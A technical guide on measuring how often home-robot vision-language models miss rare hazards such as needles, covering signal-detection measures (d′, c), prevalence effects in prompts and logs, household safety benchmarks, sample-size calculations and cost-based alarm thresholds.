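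A model that defaults to one answer can produce the same pattern. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports that simpler VLMs looking for an object among many others often answer "false" whatever the scene contains, which inflates their accuracy on scenes without the object.

Language models can be reluctant to act as well as to report. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 open models on short text questions about household and other physical situations. For example, a question might describe a very dry room and ask whether using a humidifier is wise. For every situation, the correct answer was "yes" as often as "no". Of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could estimate well, 18 said "yes" too rarely.

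To check whether models simply favoured the word "no", Dong and colleagues also asked whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" meant the model should act. A general tendency to answer "no" explained most of the reluctance to use the tool in 4 of the 16 models they checked. The other 12 remained reluctant after the researchers allowed for this tendency.

A model's criterion on these questions was a poor predictor of its criterion on other tests of when to act. Two releases of the same Mistral model, equal in size, had opposite biases. Engineers therefore need to test a model on needles directly to learn how readily it will report them.

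Some models are biased towards answering "present". In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Fable 5 caught every AI-made portrait, but its corrected d′ of 3.41 and c of −0.97 imply that it would also call about 23% of real photographs AI-made.

### Naming the hazard

In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of reluctance and a prompt change that reduced it. They cut surveillance videos from two public datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one to three seconds and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, whether each clip showed anomalous human behaviour. The basic prompts described such behaviour in general terms, for example as unusual or unsafe. A second version of each prompt also listed the dataset's classes of anomaly,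 such as fighting or theft.

With one prompt and three-second clips, the results were as follows.

| Dataset | Classes named in prompt? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | No | 4.5% | 100% |
| ShanghaiTech | Yes | 53.3% | 81.2% |
| CHAD | No | 7.2% | 95.1% |
| CHAD | Yes | 11.4% | 89.3% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the model could detect the anomalies but didn't report them without specific guidance. The ShanghaiTech results fit that account. If d′ stayed the same, the rise in recall would mean the cut moved by about 1.8 standard deviations, more than twice the shift among drivers in the road experiments.

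But naming the classes also changes the task. Running is normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area, so a model can recognise a runner perfectly and still lack the information to classify the clip as normal or anomalous. A list of classes specifies what counts as anomalous. Providing the list could raise d′, lower c or both, and we can't tell which from the published results because they don't include false-alarm rates.

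The gain also depended heavily on the prompt's wording and the videos. On CHAD, naming the classes barely helped the prompt in the table, but it raised another prompt's recall on two-second clips from 2.1% to 33.6%. On ShanghaiTech, one long prompt reached only 8.9% recall even with the classes named.

The researchers tested only one model, and they didn't vary how common anomalies were or tell the model how common to expect them to be. So the study shows that a prompt can change how often a model reports something unusual, but not that the model reported anomalies less often because they were rare. A home robot may well find more needles if its prompt mentions needles, whether or not it had any expectation of how common they are.

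### Rare in what the model reads

A VLM's answer depends on its context, which is all the input it receives before answering. A note that hazards are very rare in this home, or 200 log entries reading "no hazard", could shift the model's criterion even without retraining or a threshold change. Such a shift is the machine's closest counterpart to the low-prevalence effect in people.

The best evidence so far comes from text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Some prompts gave the share of AI-written texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

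Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave almost every text the same answer at both shares. d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The stated share therefore mainly affected the criterion, as rarity does in people.

The models differed in how much the stated share affected their answers. Raising it from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal observer would add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log odds of "AI" for every text. The base models added only 6% to 51% of that amount. After post-training, five of the six added 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Drivers in the road experiments moved their criterion by roughly half of the ideal amount, judging from their average error rates, similar to the most responsive base models.

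These ratios can change with the wording of the prompt. In one post-trained model, naming the human share before the AI share roughly halved the shift. Post-trained models also gave more extreme scores in general, so some of their larger shift may be unrelated to prevalence. Many of the models were so poor at the task that their d′ was close to zero or negative.

Suppose the home robot's VLM has a d′ of 3 and a neutral criterion, and someone adds to its prompt the true statement that 1 inspection in 1,000 contains a hazard. The table shows what happens if the model gives that statement the same weight as Laubrock's models gave the stated share of AI texts.

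| Weight given to the stated prevalence | c | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.7% | 13 a day |
| 6% of ideal (least responsive base model) | 0.14 | 8.7% | 10 a day |
| 51% of ideal (most responsive base model) | 1.17 | 37% | 5 a week |
| Ideal | 2.30 | 79% | 1 in 70 days |
| 1.3 times ideal (a post-trained model) | 2.99 | 93% | 1 in 4 years |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because they extrapolate from a text task to images and to a much lower prevalence. But they show that a true statement about prevalence could make a robot much more dangerous. Even the ideal weight would be unsafe here, because it is ideal only if misses and false alarms are equally bad.

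A log of past inspections could have other effects, because it contains the model's own answers. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions about videos, giving them clues either all at once or one at a time. When clues came one at a time, the model replied after each, and its replies stayed in the context. The video frames remained available throughout. Average accuracy was 50.0% when the clues came all at once and 39.3% when they came one at a time. Deleting the earlier replies improved accuracy in all six models tested this way, by 2.4 to 12.1 points.

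The earlier replies also made the models rely less on the video. Suresh and colleagues greyed out either the frames that contained the evidence or the same number of other frames. When all the information came in one prompt, hiding the evidence lowered accuracy by 15.0 points more than hiding other frames did. The difference was only 5.7 points in the conversations, and 13.7 points after the researchers deleted the earlier replies.

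In one test, the researchers replaced all the earlier replies with "Noted." One model, Kimi-VL-A3B, then gave "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of 3,218 questions. A robot with a long log of "no hazard" entries might copy its old answer in the same way.

Such copying would reduce hits and false alarms by the same proportion, as people's habitual presses of the "absent" key do. If the example detector copied "no hazard" on two-thirds of its inspections, its measured c would rise from 0 to about 1.2, but its measured d′ would also fall from 3 to about 1.5.

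The video study did not vary how often a target appeared. *EchoBench* (2025) comes closer by giving medical VLMs prompts stating that a doctor's recent, similar cases all had the same diagnosis. But that diagnosis is always wrong for the image, so the test measures how easily a prompt misleads the model, not how the model uses accurate information about prevalence.

### A diagnostic experiment

No published study seems to have varied the prevalence of a target in a VLM's context and then compared d′ and c. An engineer could do this with a set of photographs and the robot's existing model, keeping the images fixed and changing only the text that precedes them.

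1. Photograph the same rooms with and without a hazard, and use equal numbers of each. The test doesn't need realistic prevalence, because neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate depends on the mix of images.
2. Show each test image in a new conversation. Otherwise the model will see that half of the images contain a hazard, whatever the prompt says.
3. Vary the stated prevalence. Give no figure in one condition, and state 50%, 10%, 1% or 0.1% in the others.
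4. In separate runs, vary the history. Place 0, 20 or 200 earlier inspections before the test image, all of them uneventful and each with the answer "no hazard". For comparison, build histories of the same length in which half of the inspections contain a hazard and the answers report it.
5. Count hits and false alarms in each condition, and calculate d′ and c.

Researchers can also show the same images to people. In the blood-cell study, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, participants judged blocks of images in which 10%, 50% or 90% showed a particular type of cell. The researchers told them the percentage before each block.

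Several controls are necessary because almost any change to a prompt can affect the answer. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that text unrelated to an image changes how models answer questions about it, and that length alone doesn't explain this. One condition should therefore replace the history with neutral text of the same length. Another should keep the earlier images but delete the model's answers, to test whether the answers cause the change.

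Researchers should also ask the reversed question, such as "Is this table safe?", to see whether the model tends to answer "no" regardless of the question. If the prompt lists the possible answers, they should alternate the order. In one of Laubrock's tests, a model labeled 89% of texts as AI-written when the options were in one order and none when the order was reversed.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, should stay the same throughout. Cacioli expected changing it to shift only the criterion in language models, but found that it also changed how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

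Where possible, the engineer should record both the model's final answer and the probabilities it assigns to "present" and "absent". A model that answers "absent" to every image produces no hits or false alarms to count, but its probabilities may still shift.

The number of images determines how small a change the test can detect. Suppose d′ is 3 and rarity moves c from 0 to 0.75. With 200 images of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 0.3 for the change in c and about 0.6 for the change in d′. With 1,000 of each kind, the margins fall to about 0.15 and 0.3. A small test could therefore detect a shift like the drivers', but it couldn't show that d′ had stayed the same.

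| What happens as hazards become rarer in the context | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| c rises and d′ stays the same | The model demands more evidence, as people do |
| c rises and d′ falls | The model copies earlier answers or relies less on the image |
| d′ falls and c stays the same | The added context makes the image harder for the model to judge |
| Neither changes, and c is always high | The leaning comes from training or from the wording of the question |
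| Neither changes, and d′ is always low | The model can't recognise the hazard well |

A low d′ in every condition could mean that the hazard was rare in training, or that it is small or hard to see. To tell these apart, the engineer can photograph a common object of similar size and shape in the same places, such as a pen in place of a lancet. If the model finds the pens easily but misses the lancets, more training images of lancets are likely to help. If it misses both, the robot may need a better camera or a closer view.

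## Define the hazard and measure the miss rate

A miss rate is the number of missed targets divided by the total number of targets. Changing what counts as a target, or as one inspection, changes the rate even if the detector stays the same. An engineer should therefore define both before collecting test images.

### List the targets

A label such as "needle" leaves too much to the annotators' judgment. A used lancet on a bedside table is clearly a target and a syringe inside a sharps bin is clearly not, but a capped syringe on the table could be labeled either way. If the engineer decides such cases after seeing the results, some misses may be reclassified as non-targets and go uncounted.

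Injury records are a good starting point for defining hazards. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) drew seven categories of household risk, including fire, falls, sharp objects and toxic chemicals, from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases and from NEISS, a US database of injury reports from a sample of about 100 hospitals. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also used NEISS, to find unusual dangers that a language model might not suggest. Injury records don't cover privacy risks, such as medical records left on a desk, so privacy-sensitive objects need a separate list and score.

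A test can count a miss only if the hazard is on its list. For *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compiled safety rules for simulated homes and removed risks that were "exceedingly rare" or hard to simulate. That is reasonable for a test of common mistakes, but it discards the cases that matter most in a low-prevalence test. Pu and colleagues list six areas of the home but leave out the kitchen, although some of their videos show a microwave. Choi and colleagues note that most household accidents happen in the kitchen.

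One way to check the list is to ask an experienced carer who hasn't seen it to walk through some homes and write down anything dangerous. The share of those hazards missing from the list gives a rough idea of how much it leaves out.

### Separate dangerous objects from dangerous actions

An uncapped needle is dangerous whatever the robot does, but other hazards arise only when the robot takes a particular action. Choi and colleagues give the example of a plant next to a power strip. Neither is dangerous where it stands, and moving the power strip away is safe, but watering the plant could send water into the strip.

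EMBGuardTest pairs each photograph with a proposed action. The task is to judge whether that action would be risky in that scene. Of the 329 pairs, 179 are risky and 150 are benign. Half of the benign pairs contain a hazard and a harmless action, such as moving the power strip. The other half combine the original action with a scene without the hazard.

Even within this one set of photographs, prevalence depends on how a target is defined. A risky action is present in 54% of the pairs, and a risky arrangement of objects in 77%. A model that reported every such arrangement would be perfect if the arrangements were the targets, but it would raise a false alarm on half of the benign pairs if the targets were risky actions.

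The gap can be far wider in a home. Suppose a robot checks 200 actions a day and waters that plant once a week. The power strip is there every day, but the risky action comes up only once in 1,400 checks. A score that mixes needles with power strips would be hard to interpret, so the engineer should report the two kinds of hazard separately.

### Choose the unit

The unit of measurement can be a video frame, an inspection, a visit to a room or an hour of operation. Frames are the easiest to count but the most misleading. Suppose an inspection consists of 20 frames and the robot raises an alarm if any frame scores above the threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 6.7% per frame and independent errors, the robot will miss almost no hazards, but 75% of harmless inspections will end in a false alarm.

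Errors in successive frames aren't independent. A cup that hides a lancet in one frame probably hides it in the next, and a shiny teaspoon that looks like a needle keeps looking like one. So the engineer can't calculate the miss rate per inspection from the miss rate per frame, and has to measure it at the level where the robot decides.

Counting misses per room visit is closer to what a family cares about, because it includes hazards that the camera never saw. Choi and colleagues assume that the image shows every relevant hazard, but acknowledge that a real robot could overlook a lit stove outside its field of view. If a fifth of the needles in a room are out of view, a detector that misses 6.7% of visible needles misses about 25% of all needles.

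When a robot watches continuously, its video has no natural count of hazard-free inspections, so engineers usually report false alarms per hour instead of a false-alarm rate. To calculate d′ or c, they must first divide the video into periods.

Continuous monitoring also requires a rule for when a warning counts. For each of their videos, Pu and colleagues marked when the robot's action first headed towards danger and when harm became hard to avoid. They set the deadline for a useful warning 200 milliseconds before the second point. GPT-5.1 reported a hazard in 75% of the videos, but its warning fell between the start of the danger and the deadline in only 14%. In 38%, the warning came before the danger began. Its miss rate is 25% if any warning counts and 86% if only a warning between the start of the danger and the deadline counts.

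### Estimate prevalence

The robot's alarm rate is a poor measure of how common hazards are. The example detector raises an alarm in about 6.8% of inspections when 1 in 1,000 contains a hazard. If hazards became twice as common, that share would rise only to about 6.9%, because nearly all the alarms are false. Injury records are also a poor measure, since they leave out every hazard that hurt nobody.

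A better method is to have people search a random sample of the places the robot inspects, soon after it does. Two people should search separately, because people miss rare things too. The sample has to be large. If the searchers find 10 hazards in 10,000 inspections, the estimated hazard rate is 1 in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

An average can also hide large differences between homes. A household where someone injects insulin will have many more needles than one where nobody does. The audit should record the home, the room and the type of hazard so the engineer can calculate PPV separately where prevalence differs.

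The searchers should also note when they see the same object more than once. If a lancet lies on a table for three days and the robot inspects that table five times a day, there are 15 target-present inspections. All 15 count towards prevalence, but they provide much less evidence about the detector than inspections of 15 lancets in different places would.

### What household benchmarks measure

The tests by Choi, Pu and Lu and their colleagues are among the closest existing tests to the home robot's task. Hazards are common in all three. (Pu and colleagues' HomeSafe-Bench is a different test from the similarly named HomeSafeBench, in which models explored simulated homes.)

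| Test | Material | Cases | Share with a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBGuardTest, from Choi and colleagues | Photographs, each with a proposed action | 329 | 54% |
| HomeSafe-Bench, from Pu and colleagues | Simulated and AI-generated videos of robots | 438 | 100% |
| IS-Bench, from Lu and colleagues | Tasks carried out in a simulator | 161, with 388 risks | 100% |

Every HomeSafe-Bench video contains a hazard, so a model that always raises an alarm would have a perfect detection rate. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 97%, but its warning came too early in 54% of the videos. Pu and colleagues treat early warnings as false alarms. Early warnings give some idea of how readily a model raises an alarm, but measuring a false-alarm rate requires videos where nothing goes wrong.

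IS-Bench measures whether a model acts safely, which depends on more than noticing hazards. GPT-4o completed 81% of the tasks but only 34% safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on safety, completing 79% of the tasks overall and 43% safely. When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions, both models met more than 90% of the conditions that applied. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is recognising risks. In a separate test, they asked models to name the hazards before starting. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 48% of them, and 66% when they also gave it the outlines of the objects in view.

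EMBGuardTest includes benign cases, so it allows a fuller analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, at 58.4%, against 85.6% for people who judged a sample of the pairs. Answering "risky" every time would score 54.4%. The model wrongly flagged 83.3% of the benign pairs, so its overall accuracy implies that it caught about 93% of the risky ones and missed about 7%. That miss rate is almost the same as the example detector's, but the model achieved it by flagging nearly every pair. Its d′ was only about 0.5, against 3 for the example detector, and its c was about −1.2.

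Yao and colleagues found the opposite with a smaller Gemini model, which reported almost nothing, though the questions differed as well as the models.

### Why the scores don't transfer to a home

The share of a model's alarms that are correct depends on how common hazards are in the benchmark. On EMBGuardTest, about 57% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's alarms were correct. Choi and colleagues also tested the model on step-by-step household tasks in which exactly one step was risky. Their results imply that about 16% of all steps were risky. The model caught 88% of the risky steps but also flagged 57% of the safe ones, so only 22% of its alarms were correct. With the same two error rates and a hazard in 1 inspection in 1,000, about 0.15% of its alarms would be correct, or one in 650.

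That last step assumes the error rates stay the same in the home, which a benchmark can't establish either. A model's criterion may shift after it reads that hazards are rare or processes a long log of uneventful inspections. None of the three tests varies how common hazards appear to be in what the model reads. Some of their prompts also alert the model to possible danger. Pu and colleagues tell it that its mission is to protect the family from dangerous robot behaviour, and even the mildest IS-Bench prompt includes an instruction to consider safety hazards.

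An engineer can still use a hazard-rich test to estimate the hit rate and false-alarm rate, but the model should receive the same prompt and the same kind of history it will have in the home. The engineer can then calculate PPV from these rates and the audited prevalence. The models in these three tests are about a year old or more, so current models need new measurements.

### Enriched, staged and simulated targets

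Waiting for enough real hazards takes too long, so engineers have to collect images of past hazards, place hazards in real rooms or create them in a simulator. Each method tends to produce targets that differ from the ones a robot will meet.

An enriched test set contains a larger share of targets than normal use does. Enrichment doesn't by itself change the miss rate, but the way people find the extra targets can. An archive contains only the hazards that somebody noticed, which are probably the easier ones. If the engineer collects images from the robot's own alarms, the set will contain no hazard that the robot missed, so the measured miss rate will always be zero.

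Staging lets the engineer control how many targets there are, and it also works in normal service, where the planted targets are called probes. But people tend to place a dummy needle where a camera can see it, on a clear surface in good light. Testers can also hide targets too well, as may have happened in the undercover airport tests. It is better to put targets in the kinds of places where carers have found used sharps, including folds of bedding and the edges of rugs.

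Staged photographs can also contain unrelated cues that show whether a needle is present. If an engineer photographs every needle on one sunny afternoon and takes the needle-free pictures on other days, a model could learn to recognise the light. Photographing each place with and without the needle, minutes apart, prevents this.

Simulation makes it easy to create dangerous scenes, but it covers only what its makers thought to include. In IS-Bench, nothing changes unless the robot changes it, so a visitor can't leave a syringe out while the robot is in another room. Simulated hazards can also be too easy to see. In their step-by-step test, Choi and colleagues edited some images to make an object's state clearer, for example by adding a glow to a microwave that was on. These edits make the test of a model's reasoning fairer, but they hide misses that would occur with real camera images.

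A sensible compromise is to use staged targets in real homes to measure the miss rate, ordinary inspections to measure the false-alarm rate, and simulation for hazards too dangerous to stage, such as fires. The three sets of results should stay separate, because their average would not represent conditions in any real home.

### How many targets are enough

Suppose an engineer wants to claim that the robot misses fewer than 1% of needles. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses among n independent targets is

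(1 − m)ⁿ

If the miss rate m is 0.01, the chance that a robot finds all n needles falls below 5% when n reaches 299. A robot that finds all of about 300 needles therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that its miss rate is below 1%. The required n is roughly 3/m, so a claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000 needles. If the plan allows one miss, a claim of 1% needs 473 needles, and allowing two misses raises that to 628. The engineer has to choose the number in advance, because adding needles until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level.

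The example robot meets a hazard about once every five days. Even if each one is a different object, the robot would need about 1,500 days, or four years, to meet 300. By then its makers would probably have replaced the software several times. Somebody would also have to find every hazard the robot missed.

A detector needs a true miss rate well below the claimed limit to be likely to pass such a test. At 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of finding all 299 needles. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The example detector, which misses 6.7%, would almost certainly fail.

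The calculation also requires independent targets, and 300 photographs of 30 needles aren't independent. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of photographs by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of photographs per needle and ρ is the correlation between results for the same needle. With 10 photographs of each needle and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 photographs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. Finding the needle in all 300 would support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 5%.

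Claims about each type of hazard require a large enough sample of that type. EMBGuardTest has between 19 and 34 risky cases per category, including 28 for sharp objects. A system that caught all 28 could still have a true miss rate of 10%.

Hazard-free inspections are easier to collect, but the engineer needs many of them to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the robot raised no false alarms in 300 inspections, that would show only that the rate is below 1%, which still allows two a day. To show that the robot raises less than one a week, the engineer would need about 4,200 inspections without a false alarm. The example robot makes that many in three weeks.

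A report on the example robot might look like this, with invented counts that match its true error rates.

| Quantity | Evidence | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20 of 300 staged needles missed | 6.7% | 4% to 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 281 false alarms in 4,200 ordinary inspections | 6.7% | 5.9% to 7.4% |
| Prevalence | 10 hazards in 10,000 audited inspections | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
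| PPV in use | Calculated from the rows above | 1.4% | 0.7% to 2.5% |

The interval for PPV reflects only the uncertainty in prevalence, which is by far the largest source here. These intervals account for chance variation but not for needles that were too easy to see or homes that weren't typical, so the report should describe the homes, the hiding places, the model version and the prompt.

### RARE25, a test built for low prevalence

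A fuller example of such a test comes from medicine. In Barrett's oesophagus, the lining of the lower gullet changes in a way that raises the risk of cancer. Doctors regularly examine patients with a camera to look for neoplasia, abnormal growth that can become cancer, but few examinations find any. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a competition to detect neoplasia in images from these examinations. Eleven teams from seven countries completed it.

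The organisers released 3,095 training images, of which 158 showed neoplasia, and kept the test images private. The test set held 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia (12%). To imitate ordinary use, the organisers drew 1,000 smaller sets from it. Each contained all the normal images but only one neoplasia image for every 100 normal ones.

The main measure was PPV at 90% recall. The organisers found the threshold at which each system caught 90% of the neoplasia images, then calculated what share of its alarms were correct. The winning team combined 40 models and recalibrated their scores for the 1:100 ratio. Its PPV was 0.320 on the full test set, and its median PPV across the 1,000 sets at the lower prevalence was 0.035.

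The system had not become nine times worse. Working backwards from each PPV gives nearly the same false-alarm rate.

| | Full test set | One target per 100 normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 3,232 | 1 |
| Hits at 90% recall | 2,909 | 0.9 |
| All alarms (hits ÷ PPV) | 9,090 | 25.7 |
| False alarms | 6,181 | 24.8 |
| Normal images | 23,176 | 100 |
| False-alarm rate | 27% | 25% |

In both cases, the system flags roughly a quarter of normal images. With a hit rate of 90%, that implies a d′ of about 2. At the same rates, the home robot would raise about 50 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 280 would be real.

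The competition also shows that a developer's own tests can be unreliable when they contain few targets. One team reported 97% accuracy on images held back from training, but its system caught only 66% of the neoplasia. Calling every image normal would have been about 95% accurate. Another team reported AUROC, the chance that a random target scores higher than a random normal image. Its system scored 0.95 in the team's own tests but 0.77 on a separate development set. The team then came second in the final test.

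The final ranking was uncertain too. The winner came first in only 60% of the resampled sets, each with about 230 targets. The organisers resampled images rather than patients, so the true uncertainty is larger if several images came from the same patient.

The results might be worse in a clinic. The organisers chose each threshold for 90% recall using the test images, whereas a hospital would have to set it beforehand and might get a different recall. The 90% is also an average over easy and hard cases. Jaspers and colleagues report that every team found the advanced growths in their example images but most struggled with very subtle ones, so a clinic with more subtle cases would have a higher miss rate at the same threshold. All the images also came from one type of endoscope.

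Home robots have no equivalent of RARE25. An organiser could build one by keeping a private set of staged hazards and a much larger set of ordinary inspections, then resampling the hazards to 1 in 1,000. With 300,000 ordinary inspections, each resampled set would contain about 300 hazards. Resampling whole homes would be better than resampling single images, because the intervals would then reflect how much homes differ.

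### Why accident statistics don't give a miss rate

Companies with robots already in service may prefer to count accidents. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has unusually good figures. In September 2026 it reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The comparison covered 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

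On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an imminent hazard to public safety. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break.

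A low crash rate and repeated failures at construction zones are compatible, because a crash requires more than a missed hazard. The number of crashes from one kind of hazard is roughly

hazards met × miss rate × chance that a miss causes a crash

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets 100 closed lanes per million miles, fails to respond to 10% of them, and crashes in 1% of those failures. These failures add 0.1 crashes per million miles. Cutting the miss rate from 10% to 1% would lower a total crash rate of 1.28 per million miles only to 1.19, and random variation could easily hide that change.

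The construction-zone incidents don't give a miss rate either. Calculating one would require knowing how many zones the cars handled correctly. It would also require separating perception errors, in which a car failed to detect the closure, from planning errors, in which it detected the closure but chose the wrong path. These two kinds of error need different repairs.

Injuries would be an even weaker guide in home care. An aide has roughly a 2% risk of a sharps injury each year, so most aides working beside a robot that never detected a needle would still go the year without such an injury.

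## Choose the alarm threshold

A measured miss rate applies to one threshold. To choose that threshold, the engineer has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more hazard, a judgement that decision theory expresses as a number.

### The cost rule

Let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Suppose the robot has looked at a table, and the chance of a hazard given what it saw is P. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − P) × A, because it might be false. Silence has an expected cost of P × M, because a hazard might be there. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

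P/(1 − P) > A/M

The left side is the odds of a hazard, which equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds, p/(1 − p). The robot should therefore raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (A/M)

The first factor is large when hazards are rare, which favours silence, but a high cost for a miss makes the second factor small, which favours an alarm. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026), which treats the same problem for blood tests, notes that prevalence and cost could be combined into one weight but keeps them separate for clarity. Engineers should do the same, because prevalence comes from an audit while the costs are a judgement about harm.

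To turn β into a position for the cut, take two bell curves of equal width with peaks at 0 and d′. At evidence x, the height of the target-present curve divided by the height of the target-absent curve is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives

k = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the peaks, so the second term is the criterion, c.

If a detector outputs a probability P that a hazard is present, engineers can use the shorter version in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), which raises an alarm whenever P exceeds A/(A + M). If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should raise an alarm at any probability above about 1%. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because P already accounts for it. The probabilities must be accurate, and many detectors' scores need correcting first.

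Classifiers usually pick whichever answer is more probable, which means a threshold of 50%. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that this is the best choice only when all kinds of error are equally bad. An engineer who keeps this default is therefore treating a missed target and a false alarm as equally bad, perhaps without meaning to.

### The rule applied to the home robot

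For the example robot, the best threshold depends heavily on how bad a miss is.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cut | Miss rate | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 79% | 7 per 100,000 inspections | 75% |
| 100 | 2.27 | 23% | 2.3 a day | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 13 a day | 1.4% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best policy misses 79% of hazards. Over 100,000 inspections, it produces 86 errors on average, compared with about 6,700 for the neutral threshold of 1.50.

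The ranking changes if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the strict cut at 3.80 results in about 7,900 units, not much better than the 10,000 with no detector. The cut at 2.27 results in about 3,500. A strict criterion at low prevalence can therefore be optimal for the weights used to choose it, but wrong because those weights count misses too lightly.

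People also respond to what each target is worth. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, gave larger rewards for rarer targets. People missed fewer of the rarer targets and responded faster than when all targets earned the same, so the low-prevalence effect shrank. But people don't always adjust their criterion as easily as an engineer can move a detector's threshold. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, cite several experiments in which people didn't easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs.

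Choosing the right threshold can't make up for a weak detector. If d′ is 1.52, as Zhou measured on earthquake photographs, and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold still misses 77% of hazards. The total harm from misses and false alarms is only 11% lower than with no detector, so improving the camera or model would help more than further work on the threshold.

The formula for the cut also assumes curves of equal width. If the target-present curve is twice as wide as the other, as in the baggage data, the best cut for a cost ratio of 100 moves from 2.27 to 2.46 and the miss rate rises to 39%. When the shape of the curves is unknown, the engineer can instead try every threshold on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest total cost, as described in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning*. The engineer must first reweight the results to match the prevalence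 of hazards in the home.

### Estimate the costs

A and M measure how much worse each error is than the correct decision. Lynn and colleagues include all four outcomes in their calculation, and even correct decisions can involve some loss. If the robot finds a needle, a carer still has to remove it. So M is the loss from a missed needle minus the loss from dealing with a found one.

Most missed needles hurt nobody, so the calculation must also include the probability of injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 missed needle in 100 injures someone and that the family considers an injury as bad as 500 hours of wasted work. On average, a miss is then as bad as 5 hours of wasted work. If a false alarm wastes three minutes of a carer's time, a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms.

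Lowering the threshold slightly from its best value finds one more hazard for every M/A extra false alarms. The engineer can therefore ask carers whether they would check another 100 harmless objects to find one more needle, and then try 1,000. People may find this question easier to answer.

These estimates can be rough because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio. In the example, a tenfold change in the ratio moves the threshold by only 0.77 standard deviations. If the true ratio is 100, using 33 or 300 instead raises the total cost by about 15 to 20%, and using 1,000 roughly doubles it.

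The threshold can also vary within a home. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* allows a separate threshold for each case when costs differ, and missing a needle on a toddler's play mat is worse than missing one on a high shelf. Prevalence can also vary from room to room. In a bedroom where someone injects insulin and 1 inspection in 100 contains a hazard, a cost ratio of 100 gives a threshold of 1.50, the same as a ratio of 1,000 in the average room.

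The rule assumes that each error adds a fixed amount of harm. But the thirteenth false alarm of the day may do more harm than the first, because the carer has begun to ignore the robot.

### Fix the miss rate or the number of alarms

An engineer can avoid stating costs by fixing one error rate and accepting whatever the other turns out to be. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any given false-alarm rate, a threshold on the likelihood ratio achieves the highest possible hit rate. Fixing a rate therefore leads to the same kind of detector as the cost rule, but with a different threshold. The engineer can put that threshold into the cost rule and solve for the cost ratio it implies.

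| Requirement | Cut | Miss rate | False alarms | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss at most 1% of hazards | 0.67 | 1% | 50 a day | 12,000 |
| Miss at most 5% of hazards | 1.36 | 5% | 18 a day | 1,500 |
| At most one false alarm a day | 2.58 | 34% | 1 a day | 40 |
| At most one false alarm a week | 3.19 | 57% | 1 a week | 6 |

If a family limits this detector to one false alarm a week, the detector will miss more than half of the needles. Choosing that limit means treating a missed needle as no worse than six needless checks.

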